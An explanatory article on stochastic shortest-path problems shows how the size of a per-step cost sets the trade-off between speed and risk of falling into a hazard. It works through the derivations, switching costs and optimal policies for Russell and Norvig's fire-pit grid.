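# How the size of a step cost changes the risks an agent takes in stochastic shortest-path problems

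## What is a stochastic shortest-path problem, and why does each step cost something?

In a stochastic shortest-path problem, an agent must reach a terminal state at the lowest expected total cost, using moves whose results are uncertain. It generalises the ordinary shortest-path problem, in which a traveller picks the lowest-cost route between two towns. In the stochastic version, each choice determines only the probabilities of where the traveller will be next. Researchers use the model in operations research, robot planning and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards). In many textbook versions, the designer gives every move the same small cost. This cost makes the agent hurry, and it also affects how much danger the agent accepts on the way.

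Eaton and Zadeh formulated the stochastic shortest-path problem in 1962 as a "problem of pursuit", in which a pursuer tries to intercept a target in the least expected time while the target moves at random among a finite number of positions. They turned the moving target into a fixed destination by treating the pursuer's and target's positions together as a single state. Later authors used the names "first passage" problem and "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced the present name in 1991 in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*.

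### A grid with unreliable moves

Russell and Norvig, in the textbook chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, teach the subject with a grid four squares wide and three high. Squares are labeled (column, row) from the bottom left, and the agent starts at (1,1). A wall fills (2,2). The episode ends when the agent reaches either the goal in the top right corner, (4,3), which earns 1 point, or the square directly below it, (4,2), which loses 1 point.

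The squares are the *states* of the problem, and in each state the agent has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. The agent moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is. Going up from (1,1) therefore leads to (1,2) with probability 0.8, leads to (2,1) with probability 0.1, and leaves the agent in place with probability 0.1. These *transition probabilities*, specified for every state and action, make up a Markov decision process together with the rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

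Because the agent can slip, a fixed list of moves is not an adequate solution. The moves in the list "up, up, right, right, right" all work as intended with probability $0.8^5 = 0.32768$. Slips can also take the agent to the goal around the other side of the wall, but that adds only 0.00008, so the agent finishes the list somewhere other than the goal about two times in three. A solution therefore has to be a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action in every state. We judge a policy by its expected total reward, which is the sum of rewards in each episode it could produce, averaged by probability.

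Each move in this grid costs 0.04, so an agent that reaches the goal after ten moves collects $1 - 10 \times 0.04 = 0.6$. The best policy has an expected total of 0.705 from the start, against 0.8 for a five-move trip with no slips. To find such values one solves Bellman's equation, which sets the value $U$ of each state equal to the immediate reward plus the best average value the agent can get from the next state:

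$$U(s) = -c + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s').$$

At (1,1), going up gives $-0.04 + 0.8(0.762) + 0.1(0.655) + 0.1(0.705)$, which is 0.705 up to rounding. Going right gives about 0.631, so up is the better action. At (3,1), the short route runs up past the pit, but the best policy goes left and takes the longer route. At some other step costs, the best policy would not go left there.

### Symbols and signs

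| Symbol | Meaning | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | step cost: the fixed amount subtracted for every move | 0.04 |
| $G$ | goal reward: the one-off gain at the goal | 1 |
| $H$ | hazard penalty: the one-off loss at the hazard | 1 |
| $h$ | hazard probability: the chance that a policy ends in the hazard, from a stated start | varies with the policy |
| $T$ | expected steps: the average number of moves before the episode ends, from a stated start | varies with the policy |
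| $N$ | time limit: the number of steps after which an episode stops regardless | none |

$G$ and $H$ are both positive numbers, and the minus signs go into the formula. A policy that is certain to end in either the goal or the hazard has the expected return

$$(1-h)\,G - h\,H - c\,T.$$

Shortest-path research usually minimises a cost, while reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward. Changing the sign of the return and adding the constant $G$ gives the cost $cT + h(G+H)$, which ranks these policies in the same order. In this form, the goal has a cost of zero and the hazard has a cost of $G+H$. Many textbooks express the step cost as a negative "living reward", so $R(s) = -0.04$ means a step cost of 0.04.

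Authors differ on whether they attach the step cost to states or to transitions. Russell and Norvig attach it to states, so every non-terminal square the agent occupies costs 0.04. Hahsler's *MDP*, which implements the same grid in code, attaches it to transitions and gives the move into an exit a reward of only +1 or −1. The last move is therefore free, and a ten-move trip to the goal earns 0.64. Every non-terminal state in his solution is worth 0.04 more than in Russell and Norvig's. The start, for example, is worth 0.745 instead of 0.705. The optimal policy is the same, because adding a constant to every return doesn't change their order. However, the constant is added only in episodes that end. An agent that never reaches an exit never gets the free move, so a comparison between leaving and staying can shift by one step cost. With discounting, which shrinks later rewards, the difference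 is no longer constant, because the free move counts for less the later it comes.

A time limit makes the best action depend on how many moves remain. In *Making Complex Decisions*, Russell and Norvig put the agent at (3,1) with three moves left. It must go up, past the pit, to have any chance of reaching the goal. With a hundred moves left, it has time to go left instead.

### What the charge is for

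If the step cost $c$ is zero, the return does not depend on the number of steps $T$. Two routes that both reach the goal safely, one in five moves and the other in five hundred, are then each worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. At $c = 0.04$ they are worth 0.8 and −19. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every time step before it escapes, which "encourages the agent to escape as quickly as possible". The maze needs no goal reward, because the return is minus the number of steps and maximising its expected value minimises the expected time to escape.

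Free moves can undermine the calculation itself, which is a more serious problem than ties between fast and slow routes. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give a small example, restated here in terms of rewards. In room A, the agent can leave and collect 1, or cross to room B for free. From room B, it can only cross back, also for free. Leaving immediately is worth 1, but so is crossing to room B, coming back and then leaving. Because this is true on every visit to room A, the agent can keep putting off leaving without losing anything at any single visit, yet never collect the reward. Bellman's equation for room A is $U_A = \max(1, U_A)$, and every number from 1 upwards solves it. If each move, including leaving, costs $c > 0$, the equation becomes $U_A = \max(1 - c,\; U_A - 2c)$, and $1 - c$ is the only solution.

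Sometimes the step cost measures something real. Eaton and Zadeh wanted to intercept the target quickly, so time was the quantity to minimise. The 0.04 in the grid doesn't measure anything, but Russell and Norvig describe it as an incentive to reach the goal quickly. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use rewards to tell the agent what they want achieved, never how to achieve it. A cost in fuel or minutes easily fits that advice. A cost chosen to get the agent moving is harder to defend, because the choice of $c$ also determines how much $cT$ weighs against $h(G+H)$, even if the designer never considered the hazard.

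### The two standard conditions

A *proper* policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from every starting state. All other policies are *improper*. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis build their theory on two conditions:

1. At least one proper policy exists.
2. Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state.

If the agent can choose among infinitely many actions, the problem must also satisfy a continuity and compactness condition, which holds automatically when the set of actions is finite. On a road map, a proper policy exists if every town has some route to the destination. The infinite-cost condition means that every round trip has a positive total cost.

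Under both conditions, some proper policy is optimal and the optimal costs are the only solution of Bellman's equation. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the equation to an initial guess, converges to those costs from any guess. Earlier general theory covered only problems whose costs were all non-negative or all non-positive. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allowed a mixture, which the grid in its reward form needs because each move has a cost and reaching the goal earns a reward. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* describes the two conditions as "the boundary of nice theory", beyond which there are serious complications.

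Hahsler made a policy by drawing a random action for each square and keeping those actions fixed, and it happens to be improper. From the start, it confines the agent to the three squares of the left-hand column and the square (2,3), and no slip can get the agent out. He stopped each episode after 100 moves, and all 1,000 simulated episodes scored exactly −4, which is $-cN$ with $N = 100$. Without the limit, the total would keep falling forever.

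The same thing happens in general. Suppose that under some policy, from some state, the agent has a probability $q > 0$ of never finishing. After $n$ moves, its expected total step cost is at least $qcn$, which grows without bound, while the goal and the hazard can change the total by no more than $G$ or $H$. So any positive step cost guarantees the infinite-cost condition. Later papers use this fact. In *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022), the usual assumption is that all costs exceed a positive minimum, which implies the infinite-cost condition.

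An example in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) shows how much it matters whether the step cost is zero or slightly above zero. The agent has one state and can either stay, at a cost of $a$ per step, or leave, at a one-off cost of $b$.

- If $a$ is positive, leaving is optimal, however large $b$ is.
- If $a$ is zero and $b$ is positive, staying for ever is optimal and costs nothing.
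- If $a$ is negative, so that each step pays, staying earns an unlimited amount.

Bertsekas and Yu use this sensitivity by adding a small amount $\delta$ to the cost of every move. Improper policies then have infinite cost, while the cost of a proper policy rises by only $\delta T$, which vanishes as $\delta$ shrinks. The method finds the best *proper* policy, which need not be the best policy overall. In the case where staying is free, for example, it recommends leaving at cost $b$. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020), which studies agents that must learn the transition probabilities as they go, uses the same method for the same reason.

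### Fire pits that end the episode and fire pits that do not

In the grid, the pit ends the episode. Sutton and Barto point out that one can treat all endings, such as winning and losing a game, as a single terminal state with a different reward for each outcome. Falling into the pit is then another way to reach that state, with a cost of $H$. A policy that falls in half the time can still be proper, and all the results above still apply.

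Now suppose the agent survives the fall but cannot climb out, and each move at the bottom still costs $c$. The pit has become a *dead end*, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, discuss cases such as an aircraft that flies into a storm and may crash. Like most planning researchers, they reserve "proper" for policies that are certain to reach the goal itself. Any policy with $h > 0$ now has infinite expected cost, because even a small chance of accumulating cost forever outweighs any saving elsewhere. If some policy is certain to reach the goal, it therefore has a lower expected cost than every policy that risks the pit, however long it takes and however small $c$ is. If no policy is certain to reach the goal, as on a climb of Mount Everest, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected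 cost cannot be used to rank a careful climber above a careless one.

A time limit of $N$ steps makes the total cost of falling into the pit finite. An agent that falls in at step $t$ accumulates a further cost of $c(N-t)$ before the episode stops. This penalty is proportional to the step cost $c$, so raising $c$ increases both the penalty for falling and the cost of delay.

Kolobov and colleagues instead assign a finite penalty $D$ to failure. If the penalty applied only at dead ends, a state that can still reach the goal could have a higher expected cost than a dead end. For example, suppose a state's only action costs $\epsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with probability $\epsilon$ and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is $\epsilon(D+1) + (1-\epsilon)D = D + \epsilon$, while a dead end costs $D$. They therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of $D$, which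 caps the cost of every state at $D$. Giving up works like an extra action that leads straight to the goal, so the problem is again an ordinary stochastic shortest-path problem. In the fire-pit grid, by contrast, an agent can quit early only by reaching the pit.

A finite dead-end penalty $D$ also means that the agent will accept some risk if doing so reduces its other costs enough. In another example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. A second action costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or a dead end, so its expected cost is $1 + D/2$. At $D = 4$, both actions have an expected cost of 3. The second action is optimal when $D$ is between 2 and 4. Below 2, the agent minimizes its expected cost by giving up at the start and incurring $D$.

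## How does the step cost set the price of risk?

A shortcut past a fire pit saves time but adds a risk of falling in. The return combines both in a single number, so the step cost determines how much added risk is worth taking to save one step. We can calculate this amount for a problem with one goal, one hazard and no discounting.

Rearranging the expected return of a proper policy gives

$$(1-h)\,G - hH - cT \;=\; G - (G+H)\,h - cT.$$

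A trip with no step cost and no danger is worth $G$. Danger and delay both reduce this value. The danger term contains $G+H$ because an agent that falls into the pit incurs the penalty $H$ and also misses the goal reward $G$.

$T$ is an average over all episodes, including those that end in the pit. Falls often come early, so the number of moves and the outcome are usually correlated. The formula needs no correction for this, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its parts are correlated. But an agent that falls does avoid the step costs it would have incurred later. Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, also stop counting costs at failure in their model of mobile robots that steer around obstacles. They minimise a running cost, which ends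 at the crash, plus a multiplier $\eta$ times the probability of failure.

### Where two policies tie

Suppose a careful policy has hazard probability $h_1$ and takes $T_1$ expected steps, while a quick policy has a higher hazard probability $h_2$ and takes fewer steps, $T_2$. Their returns are equal when the extra danger costs exactly as much as the saved time is worth:

$$(G+H)(h_2 - h_1) = c\,(T_1 - T_2).$$

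Solving for $c$ gives the switching cost:

$$c^* = (G+H)\,\frac{h_2 - h_1}{T_1 - T_2}.$$

The careful policy is better when the step cost is below $c^*$, and the quick policy is better when it is above. A policy that is both slower and more dangerous than another is not the better choice at any positive step cost.

For example, suppose $G = H = 1$, a long route takes 12 expected steps and never ends in the pit, and a short route takes 4 expected steps and ends in the pit 5% of the time. The switching cost is $2 \times 0.05 / 8 = 0.0125$.

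- At $c = 0.01$, the long route is worth $1 - 0.12 = 0.88$ and the short route $0.90 - 0.04 = 0.86$, so the agent takes the long route.
- At $c = 0.0125$, both are worth 0.85.
- At $c = 0.04$, the long route is worth 0.52 and the short route 0.74, so the agent accepts the 5% risk.

### A price per step

The step cost divided by $G+H$, or $c/(G+H)$, is the largest increase in hazard probability that the agent will accept to save one expected step. With $c = 0.04$ and $G = H = 1$, this limit is 0.02, or 2 percentage points per step. The short route above adds 5 percentage points of hazard probability and saves 8 steps, which is 0.625 points per step, so the agent prefers it at that step cost.

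Researchers who study problems with several objectives often interpret the weights on those objectives as prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses the example of a mine that yields several minerals. Each way of running the mine produces an expected number of kilos of each mineral, and the day's market prices determine which way earns the most. In the fire-pit problem, the two quantities are expected steps and hazard probability, and the designer sets their relative weights, which play the same role as the mineral prices.

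How much risk the agent takes depends on the available routes as well as the price of risk. At a price of 2 percentage points per step, the agent refuses a shortcut that saves one step and adds 3 points of risk. In another maze, the safe route takes 60 steps, and a shortcut takes 10 but has a 40% chance of ending in the pit. At the same price, the agent takes this shortcut because it adds only 0.8 points of risk per step saved.

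Kolobov and colleagues assign a finite penalty to dead ends, but Otsubo (2024) writes in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* that the relationship between this penalty and the failure probability of the resulting policy "is not clear". A designer who wants the agent to fail at most 1% of the time cannot calculate the right penalty without solving the problem. Otsubo therefore makes the failure probability a constraint and minimises cost among the policies that satisfy it.

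The price does give an upper limit on risk if a completely safe policy exists and the designer knows how long it takes. Let that policy take $T_s$ expected steps. An optimal policy can't cost more than the safe one, so $(G+H)h + cT \le cT_s$, and therefore

$$h \;\le\; \frac{c\,T_s}{G+H}.$$

In the maze with the 12-step safe route, a step cost of 0.04 limits the hazard probability to 24%. In the maze with the 60-step safe route, the same step cost gives a bound of 120%, which doesn't limit the probability. A step cost that is harmless in a small maze can therefore be dangerous in a larger one.

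### Why a higher step cost never makes the agent slower or safer

In the two-route example, the agent switches only once as the step cost rises, from the safe route to the dangerous one. Even in a problem with thousands of policies, a higher step cost never makes the agent more cautious. The proof is a short exchange argument that takes the best policy at each of two step costs and compares the two policies at both costs.

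Let $c_1 < c_2$ be two positive step costs. Let policy 1, with $h_1$ and $T_1$, be optimal at $c_1$, and let policy 2, with $h_2$ and $T_2$, be optimal at $c_2$. Since each policy is at least as good as the other at its own step cost,

$$(G+H)h_1 + c_1T_1 \;\le\; (G+H)h_2 + c_1T_2,$$

$$(G+H)h_2 + c_2T_2 \;\le\; (G+H)h_1 + c_2T_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the hazard terms and leaves

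$$(c_2 - c_1)(T_2 - T_1) \le 0.$$

The first factor is positive, so $T_2 \le T_1$: the expected number of steps never increases as $c$ rises. Putting this back into the inequality for $c_1$ gives

$$(G+H)(h_1 - h_2) \;\le\; c_1(T_2 - T_1) \;\le\; 0,$$

so $h_2 \ge h_1$, and the hazard probability never decreases.

The result holds for any grid layout and any pattern of slipping, as long as the return has the form $G - (G+H)h - cT$ and each of the two policies is optimal at its own step cost. It also holds from every starting square, because one policy can be optimal from every square at once. An increase in $c$ does not always raise $h$. Between switching costs, the agent keeps the same policy, so $h$ and $T$ stay the same.

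Economists derive the law of supply in the same way, by stating that a firm's choice is the most profitable one at each of two price levels and adding the inequalities. In control theory, Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied systems such as communication networks, where an operator wants a high average reward while keeping an average cost under a cap. They subtracted $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and proved that, as $\lambda$ rises, neither the reward nor the cost of the best policy increases. This is the same pattern, with $\lambda$ in place of $c$, the cost in place of $T$, and the reward in place of $G - (G+H)h$. Their theorem concerns averages per unit of time in a process that never ends, so it does not apply directly to episodes that stop at a goal or a pit. The inequalities still hold for these episodes because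 they depend only on each policy being optimal for its own multiplier.

The opposite experiment holds the running cost fixed and raises the penalty for failure. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) proves a theorem of this kind for systems with continuous states and controls, but its measure of risk is based on variability rather than the probability of failure. As the multiplier on risk rises, the controller's ordinary cost goes up and its risk goes down.

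### The best achievable return as the step cost changes

Russell and Norvig's *Making Complex Decisions* includes an exercise on finding every step cost at which the best policy for their grid changes. The hint is to prove that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward per step. In the return formula, $h$ and $T$ are constants for a fixed policy, so a graph of the return against $c$ is a straight line. It starts at $G - (G+H)h$ when $c$ is zero and falls by $T$ for each unit increase in $c$.

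Trying all the lines is not practical. The grid has nine squares in which the agent must choose among four actions, which gives $4^9 = 262{,}144$ deterministic policies. Most of them are useless, however, and only the highest line at each value of $c$ matters. The optimal value is

$$V(c) = \max_{\pi}\;\bigl[\,G - (G+H)h_\pi - cT_\pi\,\bigr],$$

where the maximum runs over the proper deterministic policies $\pi$. The highest of a finite number of straight lines is a *convex, piecewise-linear* function. Its graph consists of straight segments, and each segment slopes downward less steeply than the one before. The kinks between segments are the switching costs.

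Adding a middle route to the earlier example produces two kinks.

| Route | $T$ | $h$ | Return | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 12 | 0 | $1 - 12c$ | $c \le 0.01$ |
| Middle | 8 | 2% | $0.96 - 8c$ | $0.01 \le c \le 0.015$ |
| Short | 4 | 5% | $0.90 - 4c$ | $c \ge 0.015$ |

The old switching cost of 0.0125 is no longer one. The long and short routes still tie there at 0.85, but the middle route is worth 0.86. This suggests a way to find the switching costs. We solve the problem at a low and a high step cost, then solve it again at the step cost where the two resulting lines cross. If no policy does better there, the crossing is a switching cost. If one does, we find where its line crosses each of the other two and repeat the check at those crossings. The search must end because the number of policies is finite.

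The slope of $V$ is $-T$, so the optimal values at several nearby step costs give the expected length of an episode without simulation. Extending the segment back to $c = 0$ also gives the hazard probability. On the short route's segment, for example, the slope is $-4$, so the expected length is 4 steps. The extended line has a value of 0.90 at $c = 0$, and since $0.90 = 1 - 2h$, the hazard probability $h$ is 5%.

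The optimal value changes continuously with $c$, but $h$ jumps. Raising $c$ from just below 0.015 to just above it leaves the optimal return at about 0.84, while the chance of ending in the pit rises from 2% to 5%. A designer who monitors only the average score would see nothing unusual where the agent's behaviour changes most. Near a switching cost, a small error in estimating a route's length or danger can change which policy comes out as optimal.

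These properties are common to problems that combine costs with fixed weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights on several rewards. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) studies a scheduler that decides when to transmit updates, minimising an actuation cost plus $\lambda$ times the frequency of transmission. Its optimal cost is piecewise linear and concave in $\lambda$, because the scheduler minimises a cost instead of maximising a return. The frequency of transmission is constant between breakpoints and never increases as $\lambda$ rises, and $T$ depends on $c$ in the same way. The proof shows that each round of value iteration preserves the piecewise-linear shape. Each round could add more corners, which could produce a smooth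 curve in the limit, but the finite number of deterministic policies rules this out.

### Routes that no step cost selects

If the middle route ended in the pit 3% of the time instead of 2%, its return would be $0.94 - 8c$. At $c = 0.0125$, that is 0.84, while both other routes are worth 0.85. The long route beats it at any lower step cost, and the short route beats it at any higher one. No choice of $c$ would make the agent take the middle route, even though a designer might reasonably prefer it as a compromise between speed and safety.

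The same problem arises in the mining example. The mine's owner may prefer a location with some of each mineral, but that location may contain too little in total to be the most profitable, whatever the prices. A weighted sum then cannot express the owner's preference.

The agent could do better than this middle route by randomising. If it takes the short route 60% of the time and the long route 40% of the time, it has the same 3% hazard probability but needs only 7.2 expected steps instead of 8. At $c = 0.0125$ the mixture ties with the two routes it combines, and at every other step cost one of them does better. So a step cost never gives the agent a strict reason to randomise. Beutler and Ross found that a cap on cost can give it one. Under a cap, the best policy is either a single deterministic policy or a mixture of two, in which the agent tosses a biased coin at each step to choose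 between them. The theorem in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* assumes that the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier. The agent then doesn't need to randomise, because every intermediate level of risk has a multiplier that produces it. In a grid, the level of risk jumps as the multiplier changes, so no multiplier produces the levels in between.

### Several hazards

With more than one hazard, the return needs a separate penalty for each. If hazard $i$ has probability $h_i$ and penalty $H_i$, the expected return is

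$$G - \sum_i (G+H_i)\,h_i - cT.$$

The exchange argument still works when the whole sum replaces $(G+H)h$. As $c$ rises, $T$ never increases and the total expected loss from hazards never decreases, but the probability of a particular hazard can rise or fall.

Let $G = 1$, and let a deep pit have a penalty of 3 and a shallow pit a penalty of 1. Falling into the deep pit instead of reaching the goal loses 4 points, and falling into the shallow pit loses 2. A 12-step route passes the deep pit and ends in it 2% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.08. A 4-step route passes the shallow pit and ends in it 10% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.20. The switching cost is $0.12/8 = 0.015$. When $c$ rises above this value, the agent moves to the shorter route, and its chance of falling into the deep pit drops from 2% to zero.

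Raising the step cost can even lower the total probability of failure. Suppose instead that the long route ends in the shallow pit 10% of the time and the short route ends in the deep pit 6% of the time. The expected losses are 0.20 and 0.24, so the agent switches to the short route at $c = 0.005$. It then fails less often, but each failure is worse. To tell whether a higher step cost has made an agent more dangerous, a designer has to check each hazard separately. The penalties in the reward also may not match the real harm. If the deep pit's penalty is too low, the expected loss can look acceptable when the actual damage is not.

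### The agent's attitude to risk stays the same

In *Making Complex Decisions*, Russell and Norvig describe the agent as "willing to risk" falling into the pit when step costs are fairly high. This willingness does not by itself show that a step cost makes the agent bolder. In decision theory, a person's attitude to risk is defined by how they value a gamble compared with a certain payment equal to its average. A *risk-averse* person prefers the certain payment, a *risk-seeking* person prefers the gamble, and a *risk-neutral* person is indifferent.

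An agent that maximises expected return is risk-neutral at every step cost $c$. If a certain 0.5 points and a coin toss for 1 point or nothing take the same number of steps, the agent is indifferent between them whether $c$ is 0.001 or 10. A 5% chance of losing 2 points always counts the same as a certain loss of 0.1. Raising $c$ increases the value of the time a gamble saves, so it can lead the agent to take more risks without changing its attitude to risk.

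The agent is also risk-neutral about time. A route that always takes 10 steps and a route that takes either 1 or 19 steps with equal probability have the same $T$, so the agent has no preference between them if they are equally dangerous. A traveller with a train to catch would probably prefer one of them. *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) contrasts minimising the expected length of a path with requiring that the path be short with high probability, which suits a risk-averse traveller better. Changing $c$ cannot turn the first objective into the second.

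### Only the ratio matters

Multiplying $c$, $G$ and $H$ by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. A step cost of 0.04 with a goal reward and hazard penalty of 1 produces the same behaviour as a step cost of 4 with a reward and penalty of 100. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list an equivalent result from consumer theory: if all prices rise by the same factor, the cheapest way to reach a given standard of living does not change.

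For the same reason, halving the step cost affects the agent's choices in the same way as doubling both $G$ and $H$. Patil and colleagues vary the failure penalty $\eta$ and keep the running cost fixed, but scaling the running cost with $\eta$ fixed would have produced the same set of policies. The split between $G$ and $H$ doesn't matter as long as every policy being compared is proper. A goal reward of 2 with no pit penalty gives the same switching costs as a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, because $G+H$ is 2 in both cases.

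Step costs from different environments can therefore be compared only after dividing each by its environment's $G+H$. Suppose a grid has a step cost of 1 point, a 100-point reward for the goal and a 100-point penalty for the pit. Its step cost is 25 times Russell and Norvig's 0.04, but its price of risk is 0.5 percentage points per step, a quarter of theirs.

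## What happens in the fire-pit grid as the step cost rises?

In Russell and Norvig's grid, the optimal policy changes eight times as the step cost rises from just above zero, each time in the action for a single square. An agent that starts at (1,1) has no chance of ending in the pit when the step cost is lowest and an 89% chance when it is highest. The rest of the grid stays the same, with exits worth +1 and −1 and a 10% chance of slipping to each side on every move.

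The eight switching costs were calculated by first solving two sets of linear equations for each policy, one for the hazard probability $h$ from every square and one for the expected steps $T$. The switching-cost formula then gives the step cost at which two policies tie. *Making Complex Decisions* gives only four of the eight values, and two of those differ from the calculated ones.

### The nine action maps

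When the step cost is below 0.0221, the optimal policy is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | → | → | → | goal (+1) |
| **Row 2** | ↑ | wall | ← | pit (−1) |
| **Row 1** | ↑ (start) | ← | ← | ↓ |

The top row and the square (1,2) keep these actions at every positive step cost. These squares lie on the route over the top of the wall, and none of them touches the pit. The actions in the other five squares change as follows, with each new action in bold.

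| Step cost | (1,1) | (2,1) | (3,1) | (4,1) | (3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0221 | ↑ | ← | ← | ↓ | ← |
| 0.0221 to 0.0274 | ↑ | ← | ← | **←** | ← |
| 0.0274 to 0.0448 | ↑ | ← | ← | ← | **↑** |
| 0.0448 to 0.0850 | ↑ | ← | **↑** | ← | ↑ |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | ↑ | **→** | ↑ | ← | ↑ |
| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | ↑ | → | ↑ | **↑** | ↑ |
| 0.7311 to 1.5643 | **→** | → | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ |
| 1.5643 to 1.6497 | → | → | **→** | ↑ | ↑ |
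| above 1.6497 | → | → | → | ↑ | **→** |

As the step cost rises, the agent's chosen move in three of the squares either changes twice or ends up aimed at the pit. In (4,1), for example, the agent moves away from the pit at low step costs, past it at higher ones, and into it at the highest.

### Why the agent stops bumping into walls

The square (4,1) is directly below the pit. At the lowest step costs, the agent there moves down into the outer wall, because a downward move can't slip up into the pit. Nine times in ten it stays where it is, and one time in ten it slips left to (3,1), so getting out takes ten moves on average.

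Moving left gets the agent out much faster, in about one move. On each attempt, the agent reaches (3,1) with probability 0.8 and slips upward into the pit with probability 0.1, so it eventually falls in one time in nine. Over the rest of the episode, moving left reduces the expected steps from 20.31 to 10.28 but raises the probability of falling into the pit from zero to 11.1%. The two actions tie at a step cost of $2 \times 0.1111 / 10.03 = 0.0221$.

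When the step cost is low, an agent in (3,2), just left of the pit, moves left into the central wall. Each move leaves it in place 80% of the time and slips it up or down 10% of the time each. It takes five moves on average to leave the square, and half the time the agent leaves downwards and has to go round again. Once the step cost rises above 0.0274, the agent moves up instead, which usually takes it to (3,3), next to the goal, but has a 10% chance of slipping it into the pit. This is the first policy change that affects an agent starting at (1,1).

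### Deriving the value 0.0274

Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the expected steps from (3,3), (3,2) and (3,1). The agent needs four moves to get from the start to (3,3) if it never slips, and 5.3125 on average with slips. From (2,1) it needs 6.5625 on average, which is 1.25 more, because moving left to the start works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it in place.

If the agent moves left in (3,2), the equations are

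$$x = 1 + 0.1x + 0.1y,$$

$$y = 1 + 0.8y + 0.1x + 0.1z,$$

$$z = 1 + 0.8\,(x + 6.5625) + 0.1y + 0.1z.$$

In each equation, the expected number of steps is one for the current move plus the expected number from wherever the agent lands, which is zero at the goal. Solving the equations gives $x = 2.3713$, so the trip from the start takes $5.3125 + 2.3713 = 7.6838$ steps on average. No move on this route can end in the pit, so $h = 0$.

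If the agent moves up in (3,2), the second equation becomes

$$y = 1 + 0.8x + 0.1y,$$

where the missing 0.1 is the chance of falling into the pit, which ends the episode. The first two equations now give $x = 10/7.3 = 1.3699$, and the trip from the start takes 6.6824 steps.

The hazard probability needs a similar pair of equations. Let $p$ be the chance of ending in the pit from (3,3) and $q$ the chance from (3,2):

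$$p = 0.1p + 0.1q, \qquad q = 0.1 + 0.8p + 0.1q.$$

The first equation gives $q = 9p$, and substituting this into the second gives $p = 1/73$, or about 1.37%. Every trip from the start passes through (3,3) before it can reach the pit, so the hazard probability from the start is also 1.37%. The switching cost is therefore

$$c^* = \frac{2 \times 0.0137}{7.6838 - 6.6824} \approx 0.0274.$$

At a step cost of 0.04, the second policy has a value of $1 - 2(0.0137) - 0.04(6.6824) = 0.705$ from the start state, which matches the value in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

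### The shortcut from (3,1)

At (3,1), the agent can go up past the pit or turn back and take the long way round. It switches to going up when the step cost rises above 0.0448, slightly more than the textbook's 0.04. Going up cuts the expected steps from 8.42 to 4.13 but raises the hazard probability from 2.6% to 12.2%. Some of the added danger comes from (4,1), where the agent can land if it slips to the right.

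In Hahsler's solution for a step cost of 0.04, the best action leads by less than 0.02 in each of the three squares beside the pit. In (3,1), moving left is worth 0.651 and moving up 0.633. In (3,2), moving up is worth 0.700 and moving left 0.681, while in (4,1), moving left is worth 0.428 and moving down 0.410. Russell and Norvig call the optimal action in (3,1) "conservative", but raising the step cost by 0.005 would reverse it. Gao (2021) notes in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* that the policy at 0.04 is not the most conservative one, because the agent already accepts some risk of falling into the pit from (3,2) and (4,1).

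The change at (3,1) makes no difference to an agent that starts at (1,1), because at these step costs it never gets to (3,1). If it slips from the start to (2,1), it moves left again.

At a step cost of 0.0850, the agent in (2,1) begins to move right. It continues along the bottom row and takes the shortcut instead of returning to the start and going over the top. From (2,1), this reduces the expected steps from 7.93 to 5.07 and raises the hazard probability from 1.4% to 13.5%. The effect from the start is much smaller because the agent still tries to go up and ends up in (2,1) only about one time in nine. The hazard probability from the start rises from 1.4% to 2.7%.

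### When the agent starts to aim for the pit

Up to a step cost of 0.4526, the agent falls into the pit only by accident. Above that value, an agent in (4,1) moves up into it deliberately. The two actions it chooses between have a convenient symmetry:

- Moving left leads to (3,1) with probability 0.8, to the pit with probability 0.1, and leaves the agent in place with probability 0.1.
- Moving up leads to the pit with probability 0.8, to (3,1) with probability 0.1, and leaves the agent in place with probability 0.1.

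At (4,1), the better action is the one that heads for the more valuable of two squares, (3,1) or the pit. The pit is worth −1. Just below the step cost $c$ at which the better action changes, an agent in (3,1) has a hazard probability of 13.5% and needs 3.82 steps on average, so (3,1) is worth $0.729 - 3.82c$. This falls to −1 at $c = 0.4526$. Above that cost, (3,1) is worth less than the pit, so an agent in (4,1) heads for the pit. The hazard probability from (4,1) jumps from 23% to 91%, and the expected number of steps falls from 4.51 to 1.50. From the start, the hazard probability rises only from 2.7% to 3.6%, because the agent rarely reaches (4,1).

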